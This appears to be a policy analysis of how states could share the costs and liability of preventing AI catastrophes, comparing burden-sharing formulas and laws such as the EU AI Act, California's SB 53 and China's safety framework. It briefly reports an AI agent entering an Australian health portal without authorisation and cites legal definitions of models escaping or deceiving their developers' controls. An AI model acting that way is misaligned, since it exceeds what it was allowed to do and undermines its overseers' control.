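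The quickest route to a ruling is probably an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, the route Vanuatu took on climate change. A majority in the General Assembly can request one without the consent of the developer states, and in 1994 it requested one on nuclear weapons over American objections. The climate opinion came 28 months after the request. The wording of an AI request would matter a great deal. The judges could reasonably answer "it depends" to a question about AI harms in general, which would cover everything from job losses to extinction. They would find it much harder to avoid answering a question about what a state must do when it knows that a model on its territory could help cause an epidemic abroad.

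## How the burden could be divided among states

Even if the International Court of Justice held that every state must help prevent an AI catastrophe, it would probably not say how much each should pay. Due diligence requires more of a rich state with frontier developers than of Malawi, but it does not set each state's share of the cost of testing models, inspecting laboratories, funding research and repairing old software in poor countries' hospitals. Governments have argued over how to divide similar costs in climate talks for more than thirty years, mostly by appealing to four principles.

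### Four principles

One option is for states to pay according to how much they contribute to the risk. Poorer countries already argue that whoever creates a danger for profit should pay to make it safe. The principle would also give states a reason to restrain their companies, because a state would pay more when its companies took more risk. The best objection is that a state's contribution to a disaster that has not happened is very hard to measure. Climate negotiators can count tonnes of carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. Computing power is the nearest equivalent for AI, but a careful laboratory may use as much of it as a reckless one, and someone who strips the safeguards from an open model needs very little.

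Another principle is ability to pay. A given sum is a smaller sacrifice for a rich country, and rich countries can raise it quickly. But under this principle, rich bystanders such as Norway and Japan would pay heavily to reduce a danger that comes mostly from laboratories in California and China. The countries that host those laboratories would also pay no more if the laboratories became careless.

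Dividing the costs by benefit received could mean two things. If benefit means the profits from AI, the United States would pay most, on the argument that a country should not keep the gains while sharing out the costs. But many people benefit without paying, such as a student in Nairobi who uses a free chatbot. If benefit means the protection that safety work provides, countries with large populations and weak hospitals would pay more. Potential victims would then be paying for protection from a risk that others created, and their need for protection is a poor reason to charge them.

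The last principle is equal shares per person. The case for it is that everyone's life counts the same and a headcount leaves governments little to argue about. One objection is that an equal charge would be trivial for an American but painful for a Malawian.

In climate debates, "equal shares" usually means instead that everyone has an equal right to emit, so countries that emit more than their share owe something to the rest. Applying this to computing power would reverse the principle, because Americans use about 18 times their share and would owe nearly everyone else. The analogy is weak, though, because people can divide the limited amount of carbon the atmosphere can absorb before warming passes a chosen level, but there is no similar stock of acceptable catastrophic risk to divide.

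The philosopher Henry Shue argued in 1999 that several everyday principles of fairness all imply that rich industrial countries should pay for environmental protection. That agreement is much weaker for AI. Germany and Japan are rich but train few frontier models, while China is a leading developer with a middling income per person. Negotiators could once leave the choice of principle vague, but for AI they would have to choose one.

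### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Climate law divides responsibility according to both contribution to the problem and ability to pay. At the Rio summit in 1992, developed countries accepted a special responsibility because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and the money and technology they had. The UN climate convention of the same year called this principle "common but differentiated responsibilities". In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues trace the principle to developing countries' fear that limits on emissions would hold back their industries, and see a parallel in current worries about AI safety rules.

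The principle worked less well once negotiators turned it into fixed lists. The convention listed the developed countries of 1992, and only countries on a shorter list had to help fund developing countries. China was on neither list, and by about 2006 it emitted more carbon dioxide than the United States. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound the United States without binding developing countries, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. The Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country set its own target instead. A fixed list of AI powers might go out of date in two or three years, so each state's share of the burden would need to be based on figures that officials update regularly.

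The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) applies the principle to AI. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and a group led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge produced the framework. It argues that developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens but have little influence on the rules. It proposes basing each country's obligations on its level of development, its technological capacity and the strength of its existing governance. The leading developers would have to assess and manage the risks of frontier models, and the people and countries those models affect would have a right to supervise them.

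The framework also proposes ways to raise money, including AI development funds at the World Bank and regional banks, and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets. This money would mostly build up poorer countries' own AI and their ability to regulate it. The group reports that, relative to income per person, AI chips cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as developed ones.

But the framework has no formula for shares, and its three criteria measure what a country can do more than the danger it has created. The criteria also conflict in China's case, since its technological capacity would give it a large share while its level of development could justify a smaller one. Because the criteria have no weights, Chinese and American officials could both endorse the framework and expect the other country to carry the burden.

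Western European governments have agreed on a formula for dividing a shared burden. Under a treaty on compensation for nuclear accidents, members contribute to a common fund based partly on their economic output and partly on the capacity of their reactors. The two factors originally counted equally, but under a revision in force since 2022, reactor capacity counts for 65% and output for 35%. The formula puts common but differentiated responsibilities into numbers, although the members were all fairly rich and trusted one another.

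### Dividing a bill of $100 billion

The table divides the cost of a hypothetical $100 billion-a-year worldwide safety programme among the United States, China and the rest of the world. The computing figures are the UN scientific panel's shares of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025. The output figures use the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025 at market exchange rates, and the population figures assume 340 million Americans, 1.41 billion Chinese and 8.2 billion people in the world. The last row uses the European nuclear weights but replaces reactors with computing power.

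| Bill divided by | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier computing power | $75 billion | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| World output | $26 billion | $17 billion | $57 billion |
| Population | $4 billion | $17 billion | $79 billion |
| 65% computing power, 35% output | $58 billion | $16 billion | $27 billion |

*Rounding makes the last row add up to slightly more than $100 billion.*

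The American bill varies 18-fold depending on the principle used, while China's changes little. China would therefore have little money at stake in the choice and could support whichever formula its partners preferred. Adjusting output for lower prices in poorer countries seems like a technical choice, but it would cut the American bill by $11 billion, to about $15 billion, and raise China's to about $20 billion.

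The countries grouped as "everyone else" also differ widely. Malawi produces about 0.01% of world output, so it would pay roughly $10 million if countries paid in proportion to output. If they paid in proportion to population, Malawi's 22 million people would owe about $270 million, or around 2% of the country's annual output. The same charge of about $12 per person would be roughly 0.014% of American output per person.

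Computing power is the least reliable basis for setting each state's contribution. The panel's figures omit secret clusters, and a Chinese company can rent machines in Malaysia. If negotiators assigned computing power to the country where the machines are located, companies could reduce their home country's contribution by moving machines abroad. Assigning it to the home country of the company that uses the machines would be fairer, but the company would have to open its records.

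Governments already accept an unequal split of the UN's costs. For 2025 to 2027, the United States owes 22% of the regular budget and China about 20%, under a formula based mainly on national income, with discounts for poor countries and a ceiling that limits the American share. For peacekeeping, the Security Council's permanent members pay a surcharge because of their special responsibility for peace, which raises the American share to about 26% and the Chinese share to about 24%. A similar surcharge for developer states would be easier to explain than a new formula. States might still pay late or only in part, as the United States has often done with its UN dues.

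### Why the kind of safety matters

Where the money should go and which countries must take part depend on how individual countries' efforts combine, which a formula for sharing costs does not determine.

Economists call something a global public good if nobody can exclude a country from its benefits and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. The eradication of smallpox is a clear example. Blomquist and 15 co-authors, from institutions including Oxford, Tsinghua University and the Carnegie Endowment, examined whether AI safety is another. They concluded that much of it is, because a lower chance of catastrophe protects everyone, but that the means of producing it often are not. For example, a safety researcher who works full-time in London cannot also work full-time in Nairobi. Like other public goods, safety tends to get too little money, because each company or country pays the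 full cost of its own efforts but receives only part of the benefit.

States' efforts can combine in three ways. If, for example, the United States, China and a third country with AI laboratories put 8, 5 and 1 units of effort into safety, the protection they produce depends on which effort matters. If total effort matters, the world gets 14 units of protection, and one more unit of effort from any of the three helps. If only the best effort matters, the world gets 8, and one more unit helps only if it comes from the United States. If only the weakest effort matters, the world gets 1, and one more unit helps only if it comes from the third country.

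#### Total effort

The safety gained by searching common software for flaws depends mostly on the total effort of all states, because every repaired flaw makes everyone slightly safer. Aid should go wherever it would get the most flaws found and fixed per dollar. The large economies have to take part, but a very small one could stay out with little effect on the total.

Free-riding is a serious problem. If each dollar of work produced $5 of benefit worldwide, spread in proportion to economic output, the United States would get back about $1.30. It might then pay for some of the work even if nobody else did. China would get back 83 cents and Germany about 20 cents, so neither would pay out of self-interest alone, though the world would gain if both did. The economist Mancur Olson observed in 1965 that small members of a group tend to exploit large ones for this reason. Blomquist and colleagues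 draw on his work to note that a great power may supply safety for its own reasons, but they warn that great powers acting separately may set off a race.

#### The best effort

Progress in alignment research may depend mainly on the single most successful effort. If one laboratory found a reliable way to make very capable systems do what their developers intend, others could copy it. If so, donors should back the strongest research groups instead of giving every country a small grant. They should still fund several approaches, since nobody knows which will work.

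Countries that do not help fund the research do little harm in this case, provided somebody has enough reason to fund it. Only a few states with strong laboratories need to join at the start. The other states become important later, when the discovery has to spread.

Safety research could be difficult to share among states because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, some of it also makes AI more capable. A technique for understanding a model's internal workings might help inspectors find hidden goals but also help engineers build a stronger model. The American government might refuse to give such a technique to China even if it would make Chinese laboratories safer. Incident-response procedures and many safety tests are easier to share because they reveal less about how to build better systems.

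#### The weakest effort

The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained this case in 1983 with an imaginary island where each family builds one section of the sea wall. The sea floods in over the lowest section, however high the others are. Similarly, one state that lets a laboratory train very capable systems without safeguards could undo every other state's caution. The World Internet Conference calls this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows.

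Rich countries have a selfish reason to help pay for poor countries' efforts to prevent AI catastrophes. Eradicating smallpox, whose last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, likewise protected Americans as well as Somalis. Despite this shared interest, the countries where the disease was spreading paid about two thirds of the campaign's roughly $300 million cost.

Countries have less reason to free-ride, because a country that neglects its own safeguards endangers itself too. The harder cases are governments that cannot afford safeguards, do not believe in the danger, or want to attract companies with loose rules. Aid helps governments that cannot afford safeguards, but it may reward those that use loose rules to attract companies, since a government could threaten to stay lax until others paid it to change.

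Whether every country must join depends on the danger. Very few countries can now host the training of a frontier model, so the risk of an accident during training depends on whichever of them has the weakest rules. The rules in a country that can't host such training, such as Malawi, make no difference. Once a company has published a dangerous model's weights, almost any country could be the weak point. The group of countries that must join will also grow as developers learn to build capable systems with less computing power.

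#### Which principle fits which task

Many tasks combine these cases. Discovering an alignment method depends on the best effort, but the method protects everyone only if even the least careful developer uses it. If it made training 10% more expensive, a company that was behind its competitors might skip it, and the discovery would protect nobody from that company's systems.

A single formula for all safety spending therefore looks like a mistake. Contribution to the risk seems the best basis for dividing the cost of testing frontier models, since the states that host the developers can also make them pay. Ability to pay suits aid to vulnerable institutions, because a hospital in Togo needs repairs no matter who caused the danger. The United States and China could afford to fund almost all alignment research themselves, and arguing over Brazil's share might take more time than it was worth.

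Keeping the tasks separate would also answer one of Blomquist and colleagues' main worries, that calling AI safety a global public good suggests everyone is responsible for it. People can now reasonably tell leading developers and their governments to make AI safe, and the label could weaken this pressure on those with the most power to act. Blomquist and colleagues suggest building up from national and regional rules, as happened with nuclear and aviation safety, so that each level of government keeps clear duties.

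### What 272 experts said

The largest recent study of expert views on who is responsible would give negotiators only limited help in finding a consensus. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds, and 214 completed all three.

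The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks and misaligned AI. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The actors were developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, companies that deploy AI, providers of data and computing power, governance bodies, users, and other people affected by AI.

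Developers of general-purpose AI received median responsibility scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governance bodies scored about the same. People affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3 for responsibility, but 4 or 5 on a separate vulnerability scale. Saeri and colleagues note that the same gap exists in aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients bear the danger, while manufacturers and regulators must prevent it. Those industries close the gap with binding standards and liability, which are still weak or missing for AI.

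The study does not distinguish between states. Its category of "governance bodies" covers every government, regulator and standards organisation in the world, so a score of 5 applies equally to the US Congress and a regulator in Malawi. Saeri and colleagues also used a single score to cover whether an actor ought to lead, whether it has the skills and resources, and whether it helps cause the harm. The last two are close to ability to pay and contribution, which are what states disagree about. An expert who gave governments a 5 might have meant that they help cause the harm or only that they had the means to reduce it.

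The panel was also mostly from North America and Europe, which accounted for 167 of the 211 experts whose region the study lists. Three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa. Experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be unusually worried about it. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took further precautions. However, a financial loss above $100 billion, roughly the damage caused by Hurricane Katrina, was enough to count as catastrophic.

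The study is good evidence that specialists want developers and governments, not users, to bear most of the burden. It doesn't help negotiators choose among the options in the table.

### Paying after the harm

States could avoid some of the argument over advance payments by agreeing that whoever causes harm will compensate the victims. This is often sensible for small and medium-sized harms, but foreign victims can find it especially hard to claim compensation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, she can probably sue the local company. It is much less clear whether she can also sue the American developer, and if so, in which country's courts and under whose law. She may also have to prove who was at fault when even the developers do not fully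 understand the system.

Nuclear law deals with this by making the operator of a power station strictly liable, so it must pay even if it was not at fault. The law also channels claims to the operator, so victims need not work out whether a supplier made a bad valve. Germany and Austria objected to channelling during the negotiations because it lets a careless supplier escape liability. With AI, it is also harder to decide which company should count as the operator. A start-up that deploys a model may have almost no money, while the company that built the model may have had no say in how the start-up used it. For catastrophic risks, the builder is probably the better choice, because it controls the tests and safeguards and is more likely to have the money.

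States can also accept liability themselves. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, regardless of fault. A Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union eventually paid Canada C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. Under a similar rule for AI, the United States would have owed Australia the cost of cleaning up after OpenAI's agent, whatever American officials had known. The US government could then have recovered the money from OpenAI, and would have had a stronger reason to supervise the company beforehand.

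#### Pooled funds

A common fund can pay victims whom no single company could compensate. In the European nuclear system, the operator's insurance covers at least the first €700 million, the state where the power station stands pays the next €500 million, and the member states together pay a further €300 million. Victims have one place to claim. But the system helps only people in participating countries. The Soviet Union belonged to no nuclear liability treaty when Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to foreign farmers whose livestock and crops were contaminated by the fallout. Several Western European governments compensated their own farmers.

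During the COVID-19 pandemic, the programme that supplied vaccines to poorer countries also ran a no-fault fund. People with serious side effects could claim compensation without proving that anyone had made a mistake, even in countries with weak courts. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns against using taxpayers' money to copy this fund for AI, because companies would keep the profits while the public covered the losses. A levy on developers would reduce that problem. The vaccine fund drew on a charge of 10 cents per dose, and an AI fund could do the same with a charge on large training runs.

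The United States and China would still find it hard to agree. Each might hope to gain from AI while leaving some of the damage to others, and investigating a claim could require a company to reveal how its systems work.

#### Losses too large to compensate

These funds are small compared with the cost of a real disaster. The three European layers total €1.5 billion. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over €100 billion. Japanese law made the operator liable without limit, but the company could not pay, so the state had to rescue it.

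An AI catastrophe could be much worse. If an engineered epidemic killed 10 million people, compensation at $10 million per death would total $100 trillion, most of what the world produces in a year. Insurers can usually pay because only a few customers suffer losses at once, but an epidemic would affect nearly all of them together. Compensation also cannot help those who died, and if everyone died, nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

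The prospect of paying for damage also deters companies less as the possible harm grows. Imagine a company worth $500 billion whose next model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the owners can lose only their company, so their expected loss is $5 billion. They would not spend $20 billion to remove the risk, even though doing so would prevent $100 billion of expected damage.

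Part of the payment therefore has to come before the harm. Governments could require developers to buy insurance, pay a levy that rises with the measured danger of their models, or meet safety standards before training. The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award extra damages when a company causes a small harm that could easily have become an uninsurable one. A foreign victim would still need a court that could hear the case.

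### What would narrow the disagreement

Nobody has yet produced a convincing estimate of what the shared programme would cost, so the $100 billion in the table is only an illustration. If essential testing and research cost $1 billion a year, even the largest American share would come to about $2 per American, and governments could accept a rough formula. At $100 billion, they would argue over every percentage point. The UN's scientific panel could ask national safety institutes what they spend and estimate the cost of each task separately.

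Charging states according to how much they contribute to the risk would be fairer if danger were measured better. Inspectors could score developers on their safety test results, the security of their model weights and their incident records, and states' shares could rise or fall with those scores. A country would then pay less for a careful laboratory than for a careless one with the same number of chips. Researchers could also check whether a safety method from one company works on its rivals' models. If it usually does, it makes sense to concentrate money on the best research groups, but if each model needs its own method, total effort becomes more important and more countries have to pay.

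Another Delphi study could score the United States, China, the European Union and poorer countries separately on how much each causes the danger, how able each is to reduce it and how much of a duty each has to do so. It would need many more experts from Africa and Latin America. The scores might show that people who seem to disagree about responsibility are answering different questions. Some disagreement would remain, since Saeri and colleagues judged that their experts' disagreements about responsibility were largely about values.

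Uncertainty about where disaster begins also makes cooperation harder. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws on experiments in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. When they did not know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Each expected the others to hold back. Governments face a similar problem in deciding what to spend on AI safety, because nobody knows how much would prevent a catastrophe.

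Mengesha proposes that AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies file plans for what they would do in specified emergencies, and that a public authority check the plans for gaps. Some might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. The proposal does not divide costs among states, but governments could adapt it to do so. The United States might promise to pay for emergency repairs abroad if an American model escaped, and China might promise the same for a Chinese one. Each could do so without admitting that its companies are dangerous, and other countries would know in advance which costs the two were willing to accept.

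## What present laws and agreements ask, and of whom

None of the main laws and agreements on frontier AI commits a state to pay for emergency repairs abroad. Governments have mostly asked companies to test their models, publish safety information and report accidents. Whom these rules protect depends on whose harm counts, who must act, who must be told when something goes wrong, what other states receive, and whether the rules are binding.

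Two cases help compare the answers. In the Australian incident, OpenAI notified the government twelve weeks after its agent entered a health portal. In a hypothetical case, someone uses an American model to make a pathogen that kills 200 people in Malawi before doctors contain the outbreak there.

### Whose deaths count

The European Union's AI Act has some of the strictest binding rules for frontier models. It applies to any company that offers a model in the Union, even one based in California. Its main safety duties concern "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and has "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact may come from a model's wide reach or from foreseeable harm to, among other things, public health, safety and society as a whole. These duties have applied since August 2025. The amendments that the European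 Commission proposed that November mainly concerned other parts of the Act, such as the timetable for high-risk uses.

On this definition, the 200 deaths in Malawi would probably not count, because an outbreak that stayed there would hardly affect the European market. An epidemic that reached Europe would count, so the limit matters little for the worst catastrophes, which would kill Europeans too. It also matters little when a company tests whether its model can help make a pathogen, because the company doesn't need to know where the victims would live. The limit matters more for harm that falls mainly on other regions. For example, a model could be very good at mobile-money fraud in East Africa and still pose no systemic risk in the Act's sense.

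California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, fills part of the gap left by a divided US Congress. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, a model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight.

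SB 53 does not say where the 50 people must live, so the Malawian deaths would seem to count. American courts often presume that a legislature is concerned with events at home, but SB 53 regulates what developers do, and deaths abroad would only help to show how dangerous their conduct was. California's legislators, whom Malawians do not elect, wrote the binding definition that covers Malawians most clearly.

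The federal government has acted on narrower grounds. A June 2026 presidential order created a "voluntary framework" for testing new models. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The 2018 statute that authorizes most such controls is meant to restrict exports that would be "detrimental to the national security of the United States" and to further American foreign policy. An official could treat deaths in Malawi as a foreign-policy problem, but the statute does not require anyone to consider them.

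China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 describes the danger in the least national terms. A national standards committee issued it on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of China's internet regulator, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The Chinese preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls the new risks disruptive and global, and describes automated cyberattacks and digital failures that spread into the physical world. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, perhaps at a speed and in a direction that people cannot predict or control.

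The framework adopts Xi's formula of "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security, which resembles the Palme Commission's idea of common security. In the same sentence, it makes promoting AI innovation the top priority.

The framework's description of the danger would cover deaths in Malawi, but China's binding rules are narrower. The measures on generative AI that took effect in 2023 apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt models not offered to that public. A Chinese company that offered a model only abroad would not have to follow them.

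### Who must act and who must be told

In the EU, a company whose model poses systemic risk must test it, including by trying to break its safeguards. It must also reduce the risks it finds and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of July 2025 gives more detail on these duties and names four dangers that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

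California requires less, because a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risk, but the law sets no minimum level of safety for models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of that size. However, the plan must cover models that a company uses only internally, whereas the European Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

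The June order lets the American government examine leading models up to 30 days before release if the developer agrees, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that a licensing system nevertheless exists in practice. The government forced Anthropic's withdrawal and also got OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6.

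This gives the American government more power over a release than California has, but outsiders can know little about how it will use that power. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A government in Africa or Europe therefore cannot tell whether American testers look for dangers to its people. A later president could also withdraw the order without Congress's approval.

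The Chinese framework makes companies mainly responsible for safety, supplemented by government supervision, industry self-discipline, public oversight and international cooperation, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). It asks them to build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal. Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped write the framework, described an evaluation system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the internet regulator's technical centre, said that regular professional testing of safeguards was still missing and urgently needed.

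The framework is guidance and carries no penalties of its own. It may still influence companies, because regulators can later turn guidance into mandatory standards. Fluegel described the framework's publisher as China's most influential AI standards body.

The binding laws require companies to report incidents to authorities within each law's own jurisdiction. Under the European Act, companies must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national regulators. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office may pass reports on to state and federal officials, but the law does not mention foreign governments.

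OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Australian incident under SB 53. Companies must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. Published accounts do not suggest that the agent in the Australian case deceived OpenAI in this way. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to report it to the California government, not the Australian government.

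The European Act's definition of a serious incident includes "the death of a person" without saying where the death must occur. A company might therefore have to report deaths in the Malawian outbreak to Brussels even though they were not part of a systemic risk, but the Act would not require Brussels to inform Malawi.

Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. Malawi would therefore have to report the outbreak, even though none of these AI laws would entitle it to a warning about the model.

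### What states have promised one another

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened for signature the first AI treaty meant to be legally binding. The treaty requires states that are parties to make sure that AI activities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess the risks and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, but the treaty fully binds only those that ratify it. To take effect, it needed five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members.

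A party need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although those activities must still respect international law. The treaty also excludes national defence altogether, along with most research on systems not yet available for use. These exemptions cover many of the activities in which a catastrophe might begin. They also give governments an incentive to securitize AI, since a government that describes more of its frontier AI as a matter of national survival can apply the treaty to less of it.

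The treaty does not settle whether a state must protect people abroad. A Malawian would have to rely on the other state's existing human-rights duties, and would face the same argument over jurisdiction as the young Portuguese who sued other countries over climate change.

Political declarations have offered more to outsiders, partly because states give up less by signing them. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, initially listed leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission as signatories. They included Albanese, who disclosed the breach of the health portal two days later.

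The Call asks companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

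Only a government can make a test mandatory for a company, and neither of the two main developer states signed the Call. The signatories could require tests for models sold in their own countries, as the EU already does, but the Call does not commit them to doing so.

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced another declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) affirms the signatories' "common responsibility" in building AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available. Here they claim shared responsibility for how AI develops, but they do not say that each state owes safety to the others' people. A later passage comes closer, with a "collective responsibility to protect citizens, businesses and institutions", but does not specify whether these are only the signatories' own.

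The declaration divides duties between developers and policy makers, whereas climate law divides them between richer and poorer states. Developers commit to disclosing what their models can do and the known risks, and to having mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment could cover an internal agent like the one that entered Australia's portal.

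Governments promise less about damage abroad. In the declaration, they only "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". Their stated reasons are to protect the people affected and to give AI companies legal certainty. All the signatories commit to sharing information about serious incidents, but they leave open whether a new cooperation mechanism would help and what it would cover. A government in Australia's position would still not know who had to notify it, or how soon.

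The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six states and ten companies, and called for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Its text and list of names changed within a day. The version that Government.nl published on 10 November added verification to those priorities. It named nine states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI.

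The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the widest participation but the weakest powers. Its mandate is to discuss cooperation and share practices, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was probably the first such meeting for many of the 118 countries absent from the main discussions elsewhere.

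Guterres told the session, in a speech published by the United Nations, that an experiment was being run on societies "without a plan and without consent". The co-chairs' summary, released on 8 September, was much milder. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists its four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise and its wider implications, gaps in countries' capacity, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None of the four mentions loss of control or weapons.

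### The answers side by side

| Instrument | Whose harm counts | Who must act | Who must be told | What other states receive | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone's, if it significantly affects the Union market | Companies that offer the most capable models in the EU | EU and national regulators | No direct benefit | Yes, with large fines |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people, apparently anywhere | Frontier developers | California's emergency office | Published safety plans | Yes, with small fines |
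| June 2026 US order and export controls | Mainly harm to American interests | Developers | US government | No direct benefit, and possible loss of access | The order no, the controls yes |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Everyone's, in its account of the risks | Companies, under government supervision | No binding duty | General support for cooperation | No |
| Council of Europe convention | People whose rights a party must already protect | States | Other parties, where appropriate | Information | Yes, on states that ratify |
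| Call for Control | Everyone's | Companies, governments and UN members | Other governments | Access to expertise and testing, with no sum or date | No |
| Paris declaration | Citizens, businesses and institutions | Companies and governments, by role | Governments and companies, with details left open | Published test results | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Everyone's | No particular actor | No one | A seat in the discussion | No |

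Most of the duties fall on companies. Where these duties are enforceable, the enforcing government either hosts the companies or controls a market they want to sell in. A state that only bears the risk can read published documents and attend meetings, but it has no right to a prompt warning, a say in decisions, or compensation. Most of the instruments that describe the danger as shared by everyone are not binding.

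One innocent explanation for placing duties on companies is that laws have to name somebody a court can punish. California can fine OpenAI but cannot order the United States to compensate Malawi. Companies also control the training and the safeguards, so it makes sense to start with them. This explains the companies' duties but not the lack of warnings to other countries, since a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento could easily forward a report.

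### Exceptions

The Council of Europe's treaty is the clearest exception on who must act, because its parties owe duties to one another. They must exchange useful information about AI's effects on human rights, including risks that arise in research and in private companies. The treaty also encourages them to involve states outside it. But they need only exchange information "as appropriate", so a government can decide that a warning would be inappropriate.

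The AI Act shows that a government can regulate AI developers based in other countries. The EU has few frontier developers, but it can impose conditions on American and Chinese companies because its market has about 450 million people. Malawi has too small a market to do the same.

Rules in one place can protect people elsewhere without anyone intending it. If a company teaches a model to refuse to help with pathogens so that it can sell the model in France, it will probably leave the refusal in the version it sells in Malawi, because removing it would usually be more work. The worldwide withdrawal of Anthropic's models may also have protected foreigners, if the models were dangerous. Such protection lasts only as long as it suits the company or government that provides it.

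Published safety information is a more reliable benefit. A regulator in Nairobi needs no permission to read the plans that SB 53 requires. The signatories in Paris also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This would save poorer countries some of the cost of testing, though tests in English may miss failures in Malawi's own languages.

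The Call for Control goes furthest towards meeting poorer countries' demands. It promises access to expertise and evaluation, which resembles what Orembo wanted for Africa, but the value of that promise depends on money, which the Call does not mention. Leaders of Kenya and South Africa signed it. South Africa had also joined China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, so a country can support strict testing and still look elsewhere for technology.

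### Who has not signed

The Call gained signatures quickly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries on 22 September. The United States, China, Japan, India and Britain had not signed by then, although Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported 26 signatories three days later, still without the United States or China. The number had reached about 30 by early November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

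*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions in Paris, but the United States did not sign the call. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, so they accepted duties in front of other governments although their own had stayed out. Britain also signed, but Google did not, even though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

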